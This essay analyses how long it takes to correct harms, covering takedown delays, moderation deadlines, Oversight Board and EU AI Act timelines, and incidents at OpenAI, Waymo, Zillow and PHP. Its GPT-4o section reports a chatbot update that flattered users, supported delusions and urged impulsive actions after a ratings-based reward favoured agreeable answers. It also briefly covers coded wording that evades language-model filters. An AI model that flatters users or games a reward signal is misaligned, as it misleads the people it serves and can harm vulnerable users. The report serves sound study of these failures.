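The studies disagree partly because they differ in what a removal takes down and when they start measuring the delay. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, a reshare that appears just before the original post comes down stays up for another 24 hours and generates further reshares. In the simulated network, it disappears along with the original. Bak-Coleman and colleagues remove even more at once, but they measure the delay from the first posts of a burst. Some of their bursts lasted only an hour, so a platform that acted a day later would have prevented none of the spread in those bursts.

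How fast posts spread probably matters more. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, accounts post at their daily rate in each step, so a step appears to stand for one day. A post that the platform removes before the next step has hardly any chance to spread. About 6% of illegal posts survive until then if the average delay is nine hours, and about 37% if it is one day. These survival rates alone would give reductions of 94% and 63%, almost exactly what Truong and colleagues report. On X, however, a post draws half its reactions in the first hour, well before the first step ends. The simulation therefore seems to overstate how much harm removal prevents after a few hours on fast platforms, although it may describe slower ones such as Instagram reasonably well.

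The results hardly changed when the researchers varied the amount of illegal content, the number of accounts that often post it and the structure of the network. None of these changes affects how far a post can spread within a day.

For fast platforms, a study of real removals supports the lower estimates. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) followed public Facebook posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They built a model to predict how much engagement a post would still receive and applied it to the posts that disappeared. The removals had prevented only 24% to 30% of the predicted engagement. Most of the removed posts were some kind of spam, according to Northeastern University (2025), so the figure may differ for more dangerous content. Laura Edelson argues there that moderation has to match the speed of the algorithm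 that recommends posts. A platform controls both speeds, so it could also do this by recommending new posts more slowly.

### The case for and against legal deadlines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and seven days to remove other illegal content. Austria adopted the same limits in 2021. The Digital Services Act has replaced both laws. Truong and colleagues point out that it contains no fixed deadline, although Schneider and Rizoiu describe it as setting a 24-hour limit. The Act requires platforms to decide on reports in a "timely manner" and to remove illegal content "expeditiously".

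The models support a deadline in one respect, since they all show that removal prevents much less harm after a few days than after a few hours. A deadline in hours is also easier to enforce than a word like "expeditiously", because a regulator only has to compare two timestamps.

However, the time limits in these laws start when someone reports the post, and most of the delay may come before that. In their 2024 transparency reports, most platforms give a median time of less than 24 hours between a report and their decision. In Germany and Austria, platforms said in 2022 that they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of a report. Platforms reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover different sets of posts from the database, so subtracting them from the database's delays gives only a rough estimate of the time before a report. But the gap between one day and Facebook's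 average of 30 days, or Instagram's 87, is too large for these limitations to explain.

Suppose an illegal post stays up for 30 days because nobody reports it for 29 days and the platform then takes a day to handle the report. A one-hour deadline would shorten the total to just over 29 days, which would make almost no difference in any of the models. Finding the post on day 2 instead of day 29 would help far more, even if the platform still took a full day to decide. As with faults in AI systems, the time before anyone notices can be most of the correction latency, and a response deadline doesn't shorten it.

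Deadlines can also lead to wrongful removals. A moderator has to consider a post's context and sometimes the laws of several countries. If a platform is penalized for missing the deadline but not for removing a legal post, its safe choice is to remove anything doubtful. France's Constitutional Council struck down the central rules of the Loi Avia, a 2020 law against online hate, because of concerns about freedom of expression. Keller and Leerssen (2020), in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, report that independent experts had documented significant problems with removals under both US copyright law and the German hate-speech law.

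The number of wrongful removals is harder to estimate. Truong and colleagues cite a study by the Future of Free Speech project, which tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Of the comments that disappeared, between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal. The share was highest in Germany, which had introduced the 24-hour rule. But platforms may remove legal comments that break their own rules, such as spam, so these removals weren't necessarily mistakes. A comparison of three countries also can't separate the effect of a deadline from other differences between them.

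Truong and colleagues propose that platforms immediately remove only obviously illegal posts. For anything else, platforms could limit the post's circulation while they review it properly. The circuit-breaker results suggest that this could preserve much of the benefit. At four hours, the circuit breaker prevented about four-fifths as many posts as removal did, and the platform can lift the restriction if the post turns out to be legal. However, if X holds back a legal post for a day, the post misses the hours in which it would have found most of its readers.

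More reviewers might shorten the time before detection. The Digital Services Act provides for trusted flaggers, organisations that are expert at recognising illegal content and report it to platforms. Schneider and Rizoiu think platforms have enough staff to deal with the reports, citing estimates of 15,000 moderators at Facebook and 10,000 at YouTube, each handling 600 to 800 cases a day. Truong and colleagues, however, describe the flaggers as a limited resource and want them to deal with the most urgent cases first. The main problem in both papers is therefore choosing what to look at first, and a deadline that treats all reports alike could interfere with that choice.

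### Moderation as feedback control

A removal deadline is the same in quiet weeks and during a crisis. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform that instead adjusts its moderation to current conditions, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. Their method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a changing system close to a target.

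Their platform has 10,000 users and runs for 100 time steps. For each post, the moderator can do nothing, warn the user, show the post to fewer people, remove it or ban the user. The target is a low level of harmful content with as much posting and engagement as there would be without moderation. The score adds up the squared relative deviations from these three goals, so being 10% off on one of them adds 0.01. Lower scores are better. The researchers tested a calm period and a temporary surge in users' tendency to post harmful content:

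| Strategy | Calm period | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Remove posts above a fixed level of harm | 0.645 | 1.263 |
| Adjust that level to the platform's total harm | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Match the action to each post's severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Controller that forecasts the effects of each action | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Controller that tracks present and past deviations | 0.061 | 0.649 |

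The two controllers did much better than the other strategies. Feedback alone can't explain this, because the strategy with an adjustable removal threshold also used feedback and scored about the same as the one with a fixed threshold. The adjustable strategy could only remove posts, which discourages people from posting, while the controllers could choose milder actions and took account of how users would behave afterwards. The scores also give the three goals equal weight, which is why removing posts above a fixed threshold scored worse than no moderation in the calm period, even though it met the target for harmful content.

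The simulation doesn't test what happens when correction is slow. At every step, the moderator sees the current state of the platform, and its decisions take effect at once. In an appendix, Tessa and colleagues add a delay to their equations, but they don't run the simulation with it. That delay begins when the moderator identifies a post, so it would still leave out the time before anyone notices the post.

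Delay could change the results considerably, because a controller that acts on old information tends to overshoot. Suppose that harmful content jumps to 10 points above its target, and that each day a platform tightens or loosens its rules just enough to cancel the deviation in its latest figures. If the figures are current, the excess is gone the next day. If they are one day old, the platform keeps tightening after the problem is over, ends up 10 points below the target, then loosens too much, and repeats the cycle indefinitely. If they are two days old, the swings grow, first to 20 points below the target and later to 40 above it. The swings would die out in the two-day case only if the platform corrected less than about 62% of the deviation it sees each day, which would also make it slower to respond to a real surge.

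The controllers in the simulation would have some protection against this, since one forecasts and the other tracks how the deviation is changing. But both are given the average user response to each action, which a real platform would have to learn from late and incomplete data. They also have unlimited capacity to intervene. The better controller intervened about 56,000 times in the calm period and 112,000 during the surge. On a real platform, any cases that needed human review would have joined a queue, so the delay would have grown during the surge.

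## How long it takes to change the rules

When a platform's rules allow the posts causing a problem, the rules have to change before faster removal or a retrained filter can help. Changing them means gathering evidence, consulting the people affected, agreeing on a text, and then building that text into labels, filters and moderators' instructions, all of which adds to the correction latency.

### From a viral clip to a new label

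In October 2022, US President Joe Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest and kissed her on the cheek. Someone looped the footage to make it look as if he were touching her inappropriately, and the clip went viral in January 2023. In May, a Facebook user posted another copy. A second user reported it, but Meta automatically closed the report without review. After an appeal, a human reviewer left the post up. The second user then appealed to the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta funds and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company.

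In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Board agreed that the post broke no rule. Meta's ban on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying words they hadn't said. This clip was made with ordinary editing and showed Biden doing something, not speaking. The Board called the rule "incoherent" and asked Meta to extend it to audio, actions and every method of editing. It also asked Meta to define the harms the rule was meant to prevent, and to label misleading media instead of removing it when it broke no other rule.

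The Board's decision and Meta's own page on the case give these dates:

| Date | Step | Months since the clip went viral |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | The altered clip goes viral | 0 |
| Spring 2023 | Meta starts to review its rule | 2 to 5 |
| 5 February 2024 | The Board rules and makes three recommendations | 13 |
| 5 April 2024 | Meta accepts all three | 15 |
| May 2024 | Planned start of "Made with AI" labels | 16 |
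| July 2024 | Planned end of removals under the old rule | 18 |

During its review, Meta consulted more than 120 outside experts and organisations in 34 countries and surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries. Its account gives no dates for drafting the new text, training moderators or retraining classifiers, so it doesn't show which step took longest.

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The labels were due three months after the Board's ruling and 16 months after the clip went viral. But Meta wrote the rule in 2020, when people could already loop a video without AI, so that gap had existed for about four years. The rest of the fault has no clear starting date. Meta says realistic AI-made audio and photos were rare in 2020 and became a problem gradually, mostly in the last of those four years. Records like these show when people complained about a rule and when a company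 responded, but rarely when the rule began to fail.

It's also hard to tell how much the Board sped up the change, because Meta was already reviewing the rule and had told the Board it planned to update it.

Meta says it has fully implemented all three recommendations. But its main new label was for AI-generated content, so it would not have applied to the looped clip. Meta also kept a more prominent label for any altered media with a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Fact-checkers could also rate the clip as altered, and had already done so for many posts containing it. But they had rated the video and caption together, so Meta didn't apply those ratings to copies with a different caption.

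### The Oversight Board's time limits

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a user has 15 days to appeal Meta's final decision to the Board. The Board then has up to 90 days to select the case and aims to decide it within another 90. Meta must carry out a ruling on the post within seven days. If every step takes the full time, the process takes 202 days.

Changing a rule takes longer. The Board's recommendations about rules don't bind Meta, which has 60 days to respond publicly. A user could therefore wait 255 days after Meta's final decision to learn whether Meta even intends to change the rule.

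In urgent cases, the Oversight Board can use an expedited procedure that takes at most 30 days. When the Board announced in 2023 that it was ready to use this procedure, it said it could publish a decision as soon as 48 hours after accepting a case. But it can use the procedure only if Meta refers the case or consents to the faster review. Even 48 hours is more than 30 half-lives of a typical Facebook post, so by then most people who will ever react to the post have done so. For most posts, the Board's decision therefore matters mainly for the rule and for later cases.

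A more recent case took longer than the Board's target. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a Facebook user posted a 23-second video of damaged buildings with the words "Live now - Haifa". It appeared to be the same video that fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), but Meta found no breach of its misinformation rules and left it up. The Board selected the case on 18 November 2025. Its article *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* dates the decision to 10 March 2026, 112 days after selection and more than eight months after the war ended. In that decision, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Board asked Meta to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

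By September 2026, more than two years after Meta reported fully implementing the Board's first recommendations on AI deepfakes, the Board was calling the company's approach "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). The 2024 changes may have been too weak from the start, or they may have become inadequate as AI video improved. The dates fit both explanations.

Meta can correct some of its mistakes with deepfakes without a new rule. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta already had a rule against hate speech but had failed to apply it.

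### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and lists 74% as implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, already company practice. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% for the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025, but that includes recommendations Meta has only promised to explore. Neither percentage shows how many rules have changed or how long the changes took.

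Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, presents Meta's view that this form of oversight can adapt to fast-changing technology. The appendix that Meta published with the report lists recommendations by status:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

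Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations on this list but only 14% of the policy recommendations. This may be because rewriting a rule takes longer than publishing more information, but it could also be because many of the policy recommendations were recent. The list covers only 89 recommendations and probably leaves out many that Meta closed in earlier years, so 14% is not Meta's overall completion rate.

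### Coded language

Users can change their wording as soon as they notice a ban. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes online communities that promote eating disorders. Their members swap letters in banned words for symbols, and they use pictures, sounds and ordinary-looking words with a special meaning within the group. Platforms usually respond by banning specific terms, which leads members to invent new ones. The paper warns that a dataset of these communities' videos goes out of date as their codes change.

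Coded wording of this kind is called algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested it on seven language models, using a dataset of 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation in English, with five levels of coding. At higher levels, the models detected the misinformation less often, but they also understood the coded terms less well. The results partly fit S-shaped curves, in which a little extra coding makes a large difference in the middle of the range and a small one at the ends.

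People who use algospeak therefore have to trade safety from the filter against being understood. With made-up numbers, suppose that a message succeeds if the filter misses it and the reader understands it. The chance of success is then the product of the two:

| Level of coding | Readers who understand | Missed by old filter | Success | Missed by updated filter | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
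| None | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Light | 95% | 30% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 70% | 56% | 30% | 24% |
| Heavy | 40% | 90% | 36% | 70% | 28% |
| Extreme | 10% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Before the update, medium coding works best and 56% of messages succeed. After it, only 28% succeed, even if the senders switch to heavy coding at once. If regular readers then learn the heavier code until 80% of them understand it, success returns to 56%, so the benefit of the update lasts only as long as this learning takes.

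The experiment measured how well codes work on language models, but not how quickly people invent or learn them. As a rough guide to speed, a new threat reached Sangfor's chatbot filter about every four days. At that pace, about 120 new threats would have appeared in the 16 months between the viral Biden clip and Meta's planned labels. The people involved and their reasons for avoiding filters are different, but a platform that had to change a written rule for each new trick would fall behind.

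A platform can avoid many rule changes by writing rules about harms instead of methods. A list of banned words goes out of date whenever people coin a new one, but a rule against encouraging people to starve themselves stays the same while the platform updates its filter and the moderators' examples, which takes hours or days. The advice from Meta's Oversight Board on manipulated media follows the same reasoning, since Meta's old rule depended on how someone had made a video rather than the harm it could do. Broad rules leave more to judgement, however, so moderators are more likely to disagree about the same post, and users find it harder to predict what the platform will allow.

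### The EU AI Act

Laws usually take longer to change than a company's rules. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks, and its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives most of the dates below:

| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
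|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text | 3.2 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3.8 |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | 5.3 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 6.6 |
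| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 7.3 |

The technology changed while legislators were negotiating. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. If they had passed the proposal quickly and unchanged, they would have had to amend it soon afterwards.

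The latest postponements came partly from delays in writing the technical standards that were supposed to follow the law. A company that meets the official standards for high-risk systems can presume that it complies with the corresponding requirements. Without them, it has to work out for itself what requirements such as adequate accuracy mean in practice. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 41 months after the request, compared with about 39 months to pass the law itself.

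In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving the high-risk deadlines. The Parliament approved the change in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and described it as a way to prevent legal uncertainty, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That was less than five weeks before the first of the old deadlines.

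The same amendment shows that legislators can act faster on a narrow problem. It bans AI tools that produce nude images of real people without their consent, as well as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material. Şeker (2026), in *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*, reports that the ban on "nudifier" tools applies from December 2026, about five months after the Council's approval. A ban on one kind of tool probably needs much less technical preparation than a duty to make every high-risk system accurate and secure.

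Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly delayed the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems, which she considers excessive, rather than reducing them. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also object, because people affected by high-risk systems will wait up to 16 months longer for its protection. Companies that prepared for the original date bore costs that slower competitors could put off.

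Even official dates can be unreliable. The Parliament's research service says the two institutions adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, before either of the June votes.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can shorten the wait to change a medical device's software by authorising changes in advance. Normally, the maker must submit the device for review again before making a significant software change. Since December 2022, US law has let makers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without another submission.

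In its final guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks that predetermined change control plans for AI software have three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

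Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to find lung tumours on scans, and the system's maker expects hospitals to buy new types of scanner. The plan could let the maker retrain the model on images from those scanners and release the new version only if it still finds a stated share of tumours without raising too many false alarms. Turning the system into a tool for diagnosing heart disease would need a new submission, because changes under the plan have to stay within the device's intended use.

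Such a plan lets the maker correct foreseen problems without waiting for the regulator. The maker still has to notice that performance has dropped, collect correctly labelled scans and run the tests. If nobody foresaw the fault, the plan probably doesn't cover the fix, and the maker may need a full review. This approach therefore suits predictable covariate shift, such as that caused by new scanners, much better than a change in what doctors consider the right diagnosis.

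### When slow rules are worth the wait

Consultation takes time, but it can change which rule a company adopts. Meta's old approach was to remove manipulated videos. In its survey, 82% of respondents favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they didn't say, and most of the experts and organisations it consulted wanted removal only for the highest-risk content. If Meta had rushed in early 2023 to extend its removal rule to every kind of altered video, it might have deleted a lot of satire and harmless editing. The Board shared this concern and thought labels would usually be enough.

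People also need time to learn new rules. Meta planned to keep its old removal rule for two months after the labels began, so users could get used to declaring AI-generated content. Frequent changes make it harder for users to know what they may post and for moderators to treat similar posts alike. Stable requirements also make it safer for companies under the AI Act to invest in compliance.

Some events happen before a consultation can finish. The Board urged Meta to revise its rule quickly because of the record number of elections in 2024. The labels were due in May, a month before the European elections, but some countries had already voted by then. The war in the Haifa video case lasted less than half the maximum time the Board allows for an expedited decision.

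In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that periodic checks can't keep up with AI systems that change after release. They want continuous monitoring and rules that adjust when a measured harm passes a preset threshold. They say organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer deployment delays, but give no figures. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article recommends. The idea is reasonable where people can agree on what to measure, as with a medical device's error rate. It is much harder to apply to political speech, because people disagree about which posts count as harmful.

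A platform could combine the two by acting quickly for a limited time and settling the permanent rule later. During a war, for example, it could label suspected AI-made footage or stop recommending it for 30 days, and let the measure expire unless a proper review supported it. This would limit the harm from a hasty mistake, but the harm could still be permanent. If a platform wrongly restricts a genuine video in the last week before an election, it can restore the video afterwards, but people will already have voted without seeing it.

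## What incident records show about the speed of correction

Most corrections to a deployed system require someone to notice the fault, decide what to do and get a fix into use, but not a new law or policy. The dates of past failures show how long each step can take. OpenAI undid a faulty chatbot update within about five days. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, still had no fix for a fault about two months after a run of incidents began. Zillow, an American property website, closed its home-buying business when it found it had paid too much for homes. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, released an emergency fix in October 2026 for a problem that some of them had known about for two years.

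### GPT-4o: about five days

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model flattered them. Some reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April, about three days after the rollout began, the fault was clear to them. They decided to act within hours. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday they started a rollback that took about 24 hours.

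The update had passed several kinds of test before release. OpenAI explains that the update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users and looked at the same kind of ratings, among other measures. The trial therefore partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce, so a more flattering model could easily do well.

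The automated tests looked good too, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the ratings instead. If the testers' remarks count as the first warning, it came before the fault reached the public.

The user ratings measured the wrong thing, but they arrived within seconds, so this wasn't label delay in the usual sense. OpenAI's first statement on the fault, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better measure, but it takes longer to collect, so a company that relied on it might notice the next fault later.

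The fix was fast because OpenAI could restore the earlier version without first understanding the fault. On 2 May, days after the rollback, OpenAI still called its explanation an early assessment. Building a corrected model would have required diagnosing the fault, training and more testing. The earlier version had also served the same users a week before, so it was unlikely to surprise anyone. The switch still took a day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

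The rollback couldn't undo what people had done while the faulty model was in use. OpenAI says the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time. With that many users, a faulty model could cause some serious harm in even five days, and nobody has published an estimate of that harm.

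### Waymo: the fault that came back

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025, and in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that construction crews had closed. The company described the first round of incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. For the second round, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of incidents from the later recall documents, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the dates of California's order.

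| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars pass ramp closure signs and enter construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee starts its review and goes on to restrict freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 19 May | The committee meets and again restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
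| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches all the cars |
| 25 June | Freeway rides begin to resume |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall |
| 30 November | Waymo still has no fix that would let the cars return |

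After the incidents of 18 May, Waymo took one day to notice, 20 more to decide on a recall and another 21 to update the last car, a correction latency of about six weeks. But the company restricted freeway driving on the second day, so passengers and construction crews were exposed to the fault for only a small part of that time.

In the autumn the exposure lasted much longer, with up to 41 days between the first of the eleven incidents and California's order. Two of the events that prompted the order happened on 5 November, when three cars entered a closure on Route 101, and 6 November, when a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

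It's hard to say how much the June software helped. Waymo had trained the cars to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards and slow down when they might be in one. The California regulator said the incursions persisted despite those steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). There were 13 listed incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but the fleet had grown, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring. The rate per freeway mile would be a better comparison, and it could have fallen a good deal without the count changing much.

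The details of the fault also varied. In April the cars ignored ramp signs, in May they drove through gaps between cones while avoiding something else, and in November one misjudged a moving police roadblock. A developer who fixes each variant after it occurs can keep finding new ones, as the filter developers did with jailbreaks.

OpenAI could go back to a version without the fault, but Waymo's older software handled construction zones no better, so the company withdrew its freeway service instead. This was much less disruptive than stopping altogether, because freeway rides were available in only five metropolitan areas and the cars kept making more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Waymo also continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. California wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before the freeway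 service resumes, and it has set no date.

The closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, but a single collision at freeway speed near a construction crew on foot could kill someone, and a later software fix could not undo that. The pause removed the danger during the months engineers needed to fix the fault.

The date of a recall filing may not show when the fault was corrected. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One was for a fault it didn't yet know how to correct. The other came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software to correct that fault on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

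A filing can also record a fix that may not work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo stated in December 2025 that every affected car had received updated software. Eleven months later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal. The December filing therefore doesn't establish when the problem was corrected.

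### Zillow Offers: waiting months for the truth

In 2018 Zillow started a business, Zillow Offers, that bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. It used a model to estimate what each home would sell for. Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, told shareholders in November 2021 that this required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. Zillow therefore learned how accurate each estimate was only months after it had bought the home.

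Zillow kept buying homes while it waited to learn what earlier ones would sell for. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, more than three purchases for every sale. Suppose the model forecasts that prices will rise by 1.5% a month and a home takes four months to sell. Its valuations will then be about 6% above current prices, and if prices stop rising, Zillow will overpay by about 6% on every new purchase. At that quarter's pace, it would buy nearly 13,000 homes before the first of them sold. In practice, asking prices and other people's sales would give some earlier warning.

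On 18 October 2021 the company stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of repairs. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business, write down the value of its homes by $304 million and cut about a quarter of its staff. The company had taken months to notice the pricing problem, but it went from a pause to closure in 15 days. It never corrected the pricing, and it was still selling the remaining homes well into 2022.

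Barton explained that house prices had risen unusually fast and then slowed, and the forecasts hadn't kept up. In machine learning terms, this is concept drift, because the right price for the same house had changed.

Press reports at the time, and shareholders who later sued, said instead that managers had raised the model's prices to buy more homes. If so, the model might have been roughly right and the company might still have lost money. Retraining would correct errors in the model but not the managers' increases, which depend on who may change an offer and why.

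Someone with Zillow's records could test these explanations by comparing the model's original estimates with the eventual sale prices. If the estimates were accurate and only the offers were too high, the managers' additions were to blame. If drift was to blame, the estimates should be too high, mostly for homes bought shortly before the market slowed. The size of the loss isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because overpaying for a home loses money either way.

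Both explanations may be partly true. Homes that Zillow bought early in 2021 had sold for more than expected, which would have encouraged managers to offer more. By the time those sales came in, the market was turning. This would be the same kind of overshoot as in the moderation example. The Zillow case is therefore weak evidence about how fast a model can go out of date, but much better evidence about the danger of expanding quickly when results take months to arrive.

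### PHP: a fix that others have to install

OpenAI and Waymo can update every copy of their systems themselves, but the maintainers of PHP can only publish a fix, which everyone who runs a web server then has to install. PHP isn't an AI system, but software patching has some of the best records of a race between defenders and attackers, and AI has recently made that race faster.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024. Nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working exploits that let an attacker run code on a server without a password. About 70% of websites depend on PHP. The code hadn't changed, but leaving the bugs unfixed had become the wrong decision. This resembles concept drift, except that a new attack method caused the change.

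Calif reported the vulnerabilities to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of confidential work followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts first. Details leaked one day before the planned release, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The foundation published the fixes on 21 October.

At least one attacker tried to exploit the flaws before the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

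The main delay came after the bugs had been noticed. According to Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), a small team of maintainers had known about the problem for two years. Most of that time passed because the bugs seemed harmless. On the day of the release, installation was the slow step. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to check that the fix was in place.

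The reports establish the dates of events more clearly than the extent of the damage. Alspach (2026) writes in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that on 21 October the security firm WatchTowr reported attempts to exploit both flaws but didn't establish how many organisations attackers had breached. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that there had been no initial wave of mass hacks, although many servers were still unpatched. Five days later, Ferreira's article ran under a headline about the exploit ravaging servers. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

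The first week may have been quiet because large hosts received early fixes, so it doesn't settle that question. Whittaker credits those fixes, but also says the flaws were hard to exploit and calls the outcome lucky. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have led to many more attacks on the same timetable.

Attackers have generally become quicker. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. If operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, about 0.2% are still unpatched after 63 days, compared with 61% after five days. In the PHP case, the first known exploitation came four days before the patch, so even an operator who installed the fix within a minute of its release could have been too late.

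Such averages cover only exploited flaws, which are the ones for which speed matters. Attackers never use most of the flaws that researchers report, so the five-day figure doesn't describe a typical flaw.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to the news site CyberScoop, the agency found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. For most organisations, the problem is therefore installing known fixes in time.

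The number of fixes people can write also limits the speed of correction. Whittaker reports that PHP's bug reports are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same. This could create a growing backlog, like the one Sangfor would have faced if its staff had kept updating its filter by hand.

### When a hurried fix causes an outage

Operators who skip testing to install a patch as soon as it appears will find out on a live system if it breaks something. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the rush to patch flaws found by AI can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

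That attribution covers only one of the outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. The outages could also have fallen in the same week by coincidence. Even so, operators have to weigh this risk against the risk of waiting.

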